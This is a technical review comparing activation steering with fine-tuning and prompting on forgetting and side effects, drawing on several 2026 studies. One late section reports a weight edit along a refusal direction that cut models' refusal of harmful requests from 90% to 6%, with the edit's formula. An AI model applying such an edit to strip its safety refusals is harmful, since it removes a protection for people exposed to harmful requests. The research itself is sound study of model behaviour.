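For each combination, Raj chose the layer by its effect on behaviour alone. The protected benchmarks were MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, and a strength was acceptable only if it met this condition on all three:

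**lower confidence bound of (steered accuracy − unsteered accuracy) ≥ −ε**

Here ε is the budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Among the acceptable strengths, Raj chose the one that changed the behaviour most, or zero if no other strength was both acceptable and useful. Raj then tested this setting unchanged on new questions. A setting "survived" if it still changed the behaviour in the intended direction and met the budget on every protected benchmark.

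| Budget | Combinations with a nonzero setting | Behaviour change held up | Budget held up | Both held up | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 23 | 9 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 48 | 44 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | – | – | 43 | 76.8% |

The survival rates leave out combinations where the search selected no steering. If those count as failures, only 9 of the 56 attempts (16%) produced a usable setting at a budget of 1 point, compared with 40 (71%) at 3 points. A budget of 5 points added three more. At 3 points, 12 of 14 settings survived for Qwen and 8 of 14 for Mistral.

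Changes in behaviour carried over to new questions much more reliably than the budget did. Across the 109 distinct nonzero settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and by 12.4 on new ones. Random vectors had almost no effect on the behaviours, whether they had the same length as the steering vectors or Raj had scaled them to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts just as much. The change in behaviour therefore came from the vector's direction, not from general disruption.

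Raj acknowledges that the low survival rate at 1 point is partly due to statistical uncertainty. Suppose steering flips 4% of the answers to 1,500 questions, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. Accuracy hasn't changed, but the margin of error is about 1 point, so the setting would fail the 1-point test about half the time on that benchmark alone. Failing the test means only that Raj couldn't rule out a loss of more than 1 point.

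### Losses outside the protected tests

Raj also ran tests that had not been used to choose the settings. With the 3-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, fell by an average of 10.24 points. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose by 6.63% on Wikipedia text. Both effects tended to be larger when the push was larger relative to the activation.

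The GSM8K figure comes from 64 questions, so a single answer changes the score by about 1.6 points. Only 14 of the 56 combinations showed a clear fall individually. The average over all 56 is stronger evidence, but it reuses the same 64 questions and might be different on another set.

On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the model picks one answer from a short list, and on HellaSwag it compares prewritten endings. On GSM8K, it has to write out a solution, and steering acts on every token. Suppose steering adds a 0.1% chance per token of an error that ruins the solution. The chance of avoiding such an error over 100 tokens is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so the model loses nearly a tenth of the problems it would have solved. On a test that takes a single token to answer, the same 0.1% would be too small to notice. Raj didn't test this explanation, and steering might also damage arithmetic more directly.

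A good MMLU result doesn't show that a steered model can still do multi-step work. *Painless Activation Steering* reports favourable results, but it uses only MMLU to detect forgetting. The retailer's model may need to work out a partial refund, which is closer to GSM8K than to a multiple-choice exam. It may also need to help a customer who writes in French, an ability that none of Raj's tests cover.

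The steering itself also showed weaknesses in free-form answers. Raj used the 3-point settings to generate answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, and an AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

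Steering changed sycophancy as intended, but steering towards refusal slightly reduced refusal, and steering away from hallucination increased hallucination. In 12 of 288 sets of three answers, at least one answer was unfinished after 4,096 tokens, and Raj removed those sets before judging. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven when steering it away from refusal and five when steering it towards hallucination. Nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings, but counting the unfinished answers as failures doesn't depend on the judge.

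### How side effects spread

Benchmarks such as MMLU show whether a steered model gives fewer correct answers, but not whether it has become less thorough or less willing to admit uncertainty. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured such changes across 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The researchers built a steering vector for each of 67 behaviours and kept those that reliably changed the behaviour, which left 47 to 52 vectors per model. For each vector, they found the widest range of strengths at which the model still wrote sensible text. They then steered at five strengths across that range on 96 prompts, and another AI model rated every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. The slope of the ratings against strength shows how much steering one behaviour changes another. Each model produced about 128,000 answers.

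Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale across the full range of steering strengths. A developer who uses only part of that range should see smaller effects. Random vectors changed the ratings by about 0.007 points.

A single pattern, running from elaborate answers to terse ones, explained about 64% of the variation in the effects. For instance, vectors that made a model show more initiative also tended to make it explain more. The retailer's politeness vector would have this kind of side effect if its polite examples were longer than its rude ones. However, answer length accounted for at most 19% of the side effects, and about half of the significant effects remained after Ong and colleagues removed the dominant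 pattern. Terser answers might also reduce accuracy on problems that need written working, but Ong and colleagues rated behaviour, not correctness.

A common way to predict side effects is to measure the cosine similarity between two vectors, which is how closely their directions match. Ong and colleagues found that it explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects on behaviours held out from the fit, and that the best of several refinements explained 23%. Raj similarly found that cosine similarity was weakly related to whether one behaviour's vector raised or lowered another behaviour, and almost unrelated to the size of the change.

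Steering's side effects are often asymmetric, even though the similarity between two behaviours is the same in both directions. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let the vector for behaviour A be (1, 0) and the vector for B be (0.6, 0.8). Their overlap is 0.6 in either order. Now suppose the next few layers subtract each vector's second number from its first. A's vector is unchanged and still overlaps with B by 0.6, so steering A strengthens B. B's vector becomes (−0.2, 0.8), and its overlap with A is −0.2, so steering B weakens A.

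Ong and colleagues therefore try to predict what the later layers will do to a vector. They use ordinary, unsteered text to learn a map from the activations at the steering layer to those a few layers later, along with a linear probe for each behaviour. They then pass the vector through the map and apply the probes to the result. For 68% to 78% of the side effects it flagged as major, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease. That is accurate enough to help decide what to test before using a vector, but not to replace the tests.

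### Steering only the tokens that need it

If steering harms answers that were already fine, those answers can be left unsteered. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, decide for each token whether to steer it. They train a classifier to distinguish activations from honest and dishonest answers, and measure how far each token lies along the honesty direction. They leave tokens on the honest side of the classifier's boundary unchanged.

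They compare ordinary steering, which adds the same vector everywhere, with two ways of moving the remaining tokens. Steer-to-Target-Projection moves every token below the boundary to one fixed target. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection reflects each of these tokens across the boundary, so a token just below it hardly moves. The table shows positions along the honesty direction for a boundary of 4, a target of 8 and an ordinary vector of length 4.

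| Position before steering | Ordinary steering | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (clearly dishonest) | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| 3.9 (just below the boundary) | 7.9 | 8 | 4.1 |
| 6 (honest) | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Herbster and colleagues tested the methods on Llama-3.3-70B, using system prompts that told the model to hide its mistakes or be dismissive towards people in distress. An AI judge scored honesty and compassion from 0 to 100. The researchers also ran MMLU and two tests of general helpfulness, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench.

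| Method | Honesty | Compassion | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, no steering | 24 | 25 | – |
| Ordinary steering | 75 | 78 | Fell on all three tests |
| Target method | 77 | 75 | Fell under honesty steering, held up under compassion steering |
| Mirror method | 62 | 71 | Held up best |
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 81 | – |

Under honesty steering, the target method damaged general ability because it treated many neutral tokens as dishonest. Tokens from MMLU and AlpacaEval prompts are neither honest nor dishonest, but in Llama they lie near or below the honesty boundary. The method moves tokens it classifies as dishonest all the way to the target, which at the chosen strength was 36 standard deviations above the average honest answer. The mirror method moves tokens in proportion to their distance from the boundary, so it barely changes neutral tokens close to it.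 The classifier was trained only on honest and dishonest answers, and including ordinary text when setting the boundary might reduce the problem.

The target method did preserve general ability under honesty steering in Qwen3.6-27B. Developers therefore can't assume that a boundary that works in one model will leave neutral text unaffected in another.

Part of the mirror method's advantage may come from its smaller effect on honesty, which it raised by 38 points while the other two methods raised it by 51 and 53. Compassion allows a fairer comparison between ordinary steering and the target method, because their scores were only three points apart. In that comparison, general ability fell under ordinary steering but held up under the target method. Both selective methods also caused less repetition in long conversations than ordinary steering did.

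Steering only the tokens the model generates, not the prompt, is another way to intervene less. It cut the honesty scores to between 38 and 42, so most of the improvement depended on changing how the model processed the prompt.

### Limiting the change in outputs, or training for it

A developer can also limit how far steering moves the model's predictions. On a set of ordinary prompts, this means choosing the strongest α for which

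**KL[unsteered predictions ‖ steered predictions] ≤ limit**

When the steering strength α is small, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of α, so halving α cuts the divergence to about a quarter. Raj cites Azizi and colleagues (2026), who used this kind of constraint while steering models to write shorter chains of reasoning.

Raj's results with random vectors suggest why such a limit could work. The random vectors disturbed predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the CAA vectors did but barely changed the target behaviour, so a well-chosen direction changes that behaviour far more for the same disturbance. But like the KL penalty in RLHF, the limit protects only the kinds of prompt that the developer measures. If the developer measures the disturbance on single tokens, the limit could also miss errors that build up over a long solution.

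Stickland and colleagues have proposed training a model to tolerate steering. This training changes the weights, so it gives up one of steering's main attractions. Setting α to zero would restore the retrained model rather than the original, and the extra training could itself cause forgetting. A developer would need to test the retrained model with and without the vector.

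## Direct comparisons of steering with training and prompting

In side-by-side tests, neither steering nor training consistently does less damage. The outcome depends on the steering method, the model and the amount of data. In a 2026 comparison of 23 methods, any steering method that had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects.

Ostermann and colleagues note that most papers compare steering methods with one another or with prompting, and few compare them with fine-tuning. Tests of steering alone, such as Raj's, can show that a steered model loses abilities, but not whether a trained model would have lost more.

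### Why the effects have to match

Suppose the kitchen appliance retailer's model replies politely 20% of the time. A steering vector raises this to 40% and lowers the model's score on a French test by 2 points, while LoRA raises it to 80% and lowers the score by 6 points. Steering does less damage here, but it also produces only a third of the improvement. To match LoRA, the retailer would need to steer about three times as strongly. The steered model would then also lose 6 points if the damage grows in proportion to the strength, or 18 if it grows with the square of the strength, as KL divergence roughly does for small changes.

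A fair comparison needs the same model, equal success on the same target, and the same tests of other abilities. Steering makes it easier to match success because researchers can vary its strength, plot the damage to other abilities against the effect on the target, and read off the damage at the level of success that training reached.

The comparison should also include prompting, which doesn't change the weights and needs no training. If a prompt achieves the same effect as steering with less damage, there is little reason to steer.

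### How SteerScope works

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced SteerScope, a suite of 15 measurements, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They used it to compare 23 methods, including LoRA, SFT and two kinds of prompting, on Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B chat models.

The methods had to make the models include a given theme in their answers, whatever the question. The paper used 500 themes, which it calls concepts. For each theme, another language model wrote 72 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same instruction, but only one contained the theme.

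One of the 15 measurements is the strength of the effect, for which GPT-4o-mini rated from 0 to 2 how clearly each answer expressed the theme. Eleven others cover side effects. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer's relevance to the question and its fluency on the same scale. Standard benchmarks measured knowledge (MMLU), mathematics, language understanding, following precise instructions, truthfulness, social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The last three concern other languages and the dependence on training data.

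Yang, Jiang and colleagues combine the eleven side effects into one score:

**side-effect score = (1/11) · Σⱼ (result before − result after) / range**

They reverse the sign for measures where a lower result is better. A score of 0.10 means the model got worse by 10% of each measure's range, on average.

### Steering against LoRA and SFT

The table shows changes on English questions, measured on the judge's scale of 0 to 2. The results cover 50 text themes, except for SFT, which was tested on 13 themes for the 2B model and 15 for the 9B model. DiffMean builds its steering vectors in much the same way as CAA. LoReFT learns a low-rank change to the activations by gradient descent. A-PSR learns a steering direction for every layer and varies its strength from token to token.

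| Method | 2B: theme gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | 9B: theme gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed simple prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| SFT | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
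| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

On this task, DiffMean, the simplest form of steering, had less than a third of LoRA's effect on the 2B model, but it lowered relevance nearly as much as LoRA did and fluency about nine times as much. Raising its strength to match LoRA's effect would presumably have done more damage.

More elaborate steering methods did better. On the 9B model, A-PSR had a far stronger effect than LoRA for about the same loss of relevance and fluency. On the 2B model, LoReFT had about the same effect as SFT with less loss of relevance and fluency. However, FLAS, another learned steering method, had nearly the same effect as LoRA on the 2B model (1.06 against 1.08) but lost more than twice as much relevance (0.67).

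AUSteer, the low-compute method that strengthens or weakens selected activations, failed to add the themes, with a change of −0.01 on both models. It also caused almost no loss on either model, so it would look like one of the safest methods in the study if judged by loss alone.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to LoRA. Yang, Jiang and colleagues tried 14 strengths for most of the adjustable steering methods and picked the best, but used a single training recipe for LoRA on each model. The learning rate for the 9B model was more than five times the rate for the 2B model, which might explain why LoRA had a weaker effect on the larger model. Yang, Jiang and colleagues also didn't rescale the LoRA update after training, whereas Xu and colleagues did.

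### Steering against prompting

Across all 500 themes, A-PSR raised the theme score by 1.20 on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with side-effect scores of 0.11 and 0.12. Every steering method that had a stronger effect than the written prompt, including A-PSR, also had a higher side-effect score.

This result doesn't depend much on weighting the eleven side effects equally. Yang, Jiang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. When every possible weighting was equally likely, the written prompt remained unbeaten in 99.8% of draws for the 2B model and 99.9% for the 9B model. Even when a few side effects dominated the score, it remained unbeaten in about 89% and 92% of draws, respectively.

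"Unbeaten" here means that no other method had both a stronger effect and fewer side effects. A developer who needs a stronger effect than the written prompt provides might still choose A-PSR. On the 9B model, the fixed simple prompt was slightly more effective than A-PSR, but it reduced relevance more than twice as much. A-PSR is trained to reproduce the written prompts' effect inside the model, so its success partly depends on prompting.

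### What SteerScope adds to AxBench

SteerScope builds on AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) that also compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on 500 themes. AxBench limited its side effects to relevance and fluency, and combined both with theme expression in one score:

**overall = 3 / (1/theme + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)**

The overall score is zero if any rating is zero, so an ordinary answer with perfect relevance and fluency but no theme scores 0. If steering adds the theme but halves the relevance, the ratings become 2, 1 and 2, and the score rises to 1.5. A method can therefore score higher by adding the theme even when it makes the answer much less useful.

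By this score, A-PSR beat the written prompt on the 50 text themes, gaining 0.95 against 0.84 on the 2B model and 1.18 against 1.03 on the 9B model. The prompt did better only when Yang, Jiang and colleagues counted more side effects.

A test of only relevance and fluency could miss larger side effects. In the table, A-PSR's losses on the 9B model are 10% of the range for relevance and 5% for fluency. By a rough calculation, if the losses were similar across all 500 themes, the other nine side effects must have averaged about 13% to produce a side-effect score of 0.12.

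MMLU and MATH (a set of mathematics problems) would be the most useful of those nine for studying concept forgetting. Yang, Jiang and colleagues graph these results without giving exact figures for LoRA and SFT. The clearest numerical comparison between steering and training is therefore of relevance and fluency rather than lost knowledge.

Even the relevance figures are hard to apply to other targets, such as politeness, that don't require an answer to go off topic. The instructions for writing the training answers and the prompts called for the theme even where it didn't fit the question. If the theme is sailing and a customer asks about an oven, a successful answer has to go off topic. The LoRA and SFT models were trained on such answers, so part of their lost relevance reflects how well they learned the task.

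The SFT figures are the least certain, because SFT covered only 20 of the 500 themes, and only some of those were text themes. Both models are also small by current standards. The judge is a less serious concern, because in AxBench its ratings correlated with people's at 0.58, about as well as people's ratings correlated with one another (0.57). However, only five people took part, and each rated 30 answers.

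### Other languages and smaller datasets

Yang, Jiang and colleagues also asked the same questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, without changing the training. On the 2B model, DiffMean still added the theme about as well as in English, but its relevance loss grew from 0.27 to 0.61 and its fluency loss from 0.26 to 0.58. Relevance loss also grew for LoRA, from 0.30 to 0.47, and for the written prompt, from 0.11 to 0.20.

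On the 9B model, relevance loss rose less with A-PSR (from 0.20 to 0.27) than with LoRA (from 0.19 to 0.51). The retailer therefore can't assume that a method with mild side effects in English will have equally mild ones for a customer writing in Spanish, whether the method changes weights or activations.

Training also tends to need more data. With 24 example answers per theme instead of 144, LoRA improved the 9B model's overall score by only 0.09, while A-PSR improved it by 0.91. The gap was smaller on the 2B model, where LoRA improved the score by 0.39 and A-PSR by 0.63.

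*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports a similar advantage for steering on small datasets. It compares LoRA with SKOP, a method that steers part of the attention mechanism, on truthful answering with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. LoRA had less effect on truthful answering than SKOP and reduced general usefulness more, and this loss grew as LoRA received more examples. SKOP kept usefulness close to that of the unsteered model. However, the comparison covers only one task, comes from the paper that introduced SKOP, and isn't presented as exhaustive.

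### Steering against an adapter on logic problems

Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could help language models judge an argument by its logic (*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*). Models often accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is believable. For example, "All dogs are animals; poodles are animals; therefore poodles are dogs" ends with a true statement that doesn't follow from the other two.

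The researchers paired ordinary arguments with versions that use letters instead of nouns. They trained a small network for each steered layer to take the model's activation for an ordinary argument and predict an activation for an abstract one with the same validity. While the model reads the argument, the method blends its activation h with the prediction ĥ:

**h′ = (1 − α)h + αĥ**

The strength α increases towards the end of the argument. The model has to process each argument twice, because the prediction depends on the last token.

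Their main measure combines accuracy with a penalty for relying on believability:

**score = accuracy × (1 − gap)**

The gap is the difference in accuracy between arguments where logic and believability agree and arguments where they conflict. A model that gets 95% of the first group right and 65% of the second has an accuracy of 80% and a gap of 0.30, so it scores 56%.

The comparison method, which the paper calls SFT, is PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, not full fine-tuning. The table averages results across the three models on which Maraia and colleagues tested every method: Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

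| Language of the arguments | Original model | Prompt to reason in steps | Steering | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.3 | 62.0 | 96.5 | 95.2 |
| Six widely used languages | 38.9 | 50.1 | 83.5 | 85.4 |
| Bengali, Swahili and Telugu | 49.9 | 52.9 | 63.8 | 66.9 |

Steering was slightly ahead in English and PiSSA in the other languages. Steering leads in all three groups in the paper's averages, but only because these include six models for steering and three for PiSSA outside English. Its lead in English comes entirely from Mistral, where steering scored 96.1 and PiSSA 88.1. Maraia and colleagues trained PiSSA on one split of the data but averaged steering over three, so differences of a point or two mean little.

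Prompting did much worse here than in SteerScope. A model will mention sailing if asked, but asking it to reason carefully doesn't necessarily correct its logic.

The two methods achieved similar success, which would have been a good basis for comparing their side effects, but the paper's main results report these only for steering. At the chosen steering strengths, perplexity rose by no more than 5%, and scores fell more on factual exam questions than on reasoning questions. Maraia and colleagues warn that fine-tuning risks catastrophic forgetting, which is plausible given PiSSA's large losses in PEFT-Arena, but they don't report the same tests for their PiSSA models.

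### A weight change is a shift that depends on the input

Steering and training can produce such similar results partly because a weight change also shifts activations. Since (W + ΔW)h = Wh + ΔWh, it adds ΔWh to the layer's output, much as steering adds αv. For a LoRA adapter of rank one, ΔW is the product of a column b and a row aᵀ, so

**ΔWh = b(aᵀh) = (a·h)b**

This shift always points along b, like a steering vector, but its strength is a·h, which the layer computes afresh for each input.

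Suppose b is (4, 3), the retailer's politeness vector, and a is (0.5, 0). If a customer's question has the activation (2, 0), the strength is 1 and the layer adds all of b. For a Python question with the activation (0, 6), the strength is 0, so the layer doesn't change the activation. A fixed steering vector would shift both activations, so training can in principle be more selective than simple steering.

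Training may not find such a selective a. If the training data contain only customer questions, an a of (0.5, 0.5) fits a question at (2, 0) equally well, but it would shift the Python question three times as strongly as the customer's.

A-PSR also varies its strength with the activation, so it is more like a rank-one adapter than DiffMean is. This may help explain why A-PSR did better in SteerScope, but it also differs from DiffMean in acting at every layer and learning its direction by gradient descent.

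Adila and colleagues, whose trained shifts came close to full fine-tuning, take the resemblance further. After each block, their method changes the activation to

**h + W₂φ(W₁h)**

W₁ compresses the activation to a few numbers, φ either applies a nonlinear function to them or leaves them unchanged, and W₂ expands the result to full size. The researchers trained a separate version for each of six benchmarks. On average, the trained shifts scored 2.0 points higher than LoRA on Llama-3.2-1B and 1.0 higher on Gemma-3-1B, but 1.7 lower on Qwen3-4B. With reinforcement learning, a small reasoning model reached 84.7% on grade-school maths using the trained shifts and 81.5% using LoRA.

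These experiments measure how well each model learned its new task. Adila and colleagues didn't check, for example, whether a model trained on maths had become worse at the common-sense questions. Their results show that a model can learn nearly as much through steering as through full fine-tuning, but not that it forgets less with steering.

Fixed steering vectors learn some tasks better than others. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) trained such vectors to reproduce what image and video models had gained from other kinds of training. For reinforcement learning, the vectors did about as well as a LoRA of the same size on three models and better on a fourth. But on drawing fictional people the original model didn't know, they recovered only 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness from full-sized LoRA adapters, while a LoRA with as few parameters as the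 vectors recovered more. If steering can't learn a task as well as training does, the two methods' forgetting can't be compared at equal task performance.

The disagreement over whether ReFT counts as steering affects these comparisons too. SteerScope counts LoReFT, a ReFT method, as steering, but *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) classifies ReFT as fine-tuning.

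### Testing the case for specificity

Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering suits changes that should be local, temporary and easy to undo. They rate specificity as good for all three types of steering they discuss, mixed for LoRA and prompting, and poor for full fine-tuning and RLHF. SteerScope roughly tests these ratings. The last two columns of the table below show the combined loss of relevance and fluency divided by the theme gain, so lower is better. SAE refers to steering along directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates activations into many features.

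| Method | Specificity rating for its type | Loss per point gained, 2B | Loss per point gained, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Mixed | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| LoRA | Mixed | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| SFT | Poor | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| DiffMean | Good | 1.67 | 1.13 |
| LoReFT | Good | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| A-PSR | Good | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| SAE | Good | 1.77 | 2.69 |

The ratings correctly rank full fine-tuning below LoRA, but they are much less accurate for the steering methods. Of those methods, only A-PSR had a lower loss per point than LoRA, and only on the 9B model. DiffMean and SAE did worse than SFT on both models, although the ratings rank them well above it.

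These ratios treat relevance and fluency as equally valuable, would change at other steering strengths, and come from targets that pull answers off topic. They are still a good reason not to rate steering as a whole above LoRA.

The ratings are hard to compare partly because they rest on different kinds of evidence. For difference-based steering, Ostermann and colleagues cite losses of only 2% to 4% on MMLU in the original CAA experiments. But they give LoRA a mixed rating because it adapts a model to whole tasks rather than to details of behaviour, and they rate ReFT well because developers can choose the layers and positions where it acts. Those reasons concern how LoRA and ReFT work rather than how much they reduce a model's other abilities.

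Their argument that steering is reversible is sounder, but it doesn't favor steering over adapters, which they also rate well on reversibility. They rate only full fine-tuning and RLHF poorly, and keeping a copy of the old weights makes those reversible too.

### Steering built into the weights

Developers sometimes write steering into a model permanently, so that it works without special software. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, investigated what happens when someone later fine-tunes such a model. Let d be a direction of length one that represents a behaviour such as refusal. To weaken the behaviour, they changed each matrix W that writes to the model's running activation:

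**W′ = W − a · d(dᵀW)**

With a = 1, the matrix can no longer write anything along d. Replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens the behaviour instead.

The researchers made two such edits, one to suppress refusal and one to shorten answers, in five models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They then trained every weight with either SFT on general instructions or RLHF using PPO. About 0.1% of the SFT examples were refusals. The table shows averages over the five models.

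| Measure | Original | After the edit | Edit, then SFT | Edit, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Tokens in a brief answer | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

SFT removed 69% of the edit's effect on refusal, on average. RLHF removed only 2%, but Glass and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures because the SFT and RLHF runs used different data and settings. The effect on length survived SFT completely in the three Llama models, but only 29% of it remained in Qwen3-14B and none in SOLAR-10.7B. After RLHF, it survived in all five models. Unedited models' answers averaged 95.9 tokens after the same RLHF training, so RLHF alone doesn't explain the edited models' short answers.

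The training restored refusal by some means other than reversing the edit. Glass and colleagues measured how much of each matrix's original ability to write along d had come back, and found an average of 0.4% and a maximum of 0.79%.

A small proportion of contrary examples apparently restored much of the refusal. This resembles the quick recoveries that Zheng and colleagues found after fine-tuning, and suggests that the edit had hidden the models' ability to refuse without removing it. The study didn't test whether the edited models lost other abilities, so it can't show whether steering causes less forgetting than training.

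Steering is harder to undo when it is built into a model's weights and the model is then trained further. Immediately after the edit, a developer who kept the old weights can restore them exactly. After further training, restoring them would also discard whatever the model has since learned. Removing only the edit wouldn't give the model that the same training would have produced without it, because the later weight changes were learned with the edit in place. For example, a retailer that builds in an edit to shorten its model's answers and then fine-tunes the model on new conversations should check the length of the answers again. If the retailer instead applies a steering vector while the model runs, it can still switch the vector off after fine-tuning, though a vector made for the old weights may need retesting on the new ones.
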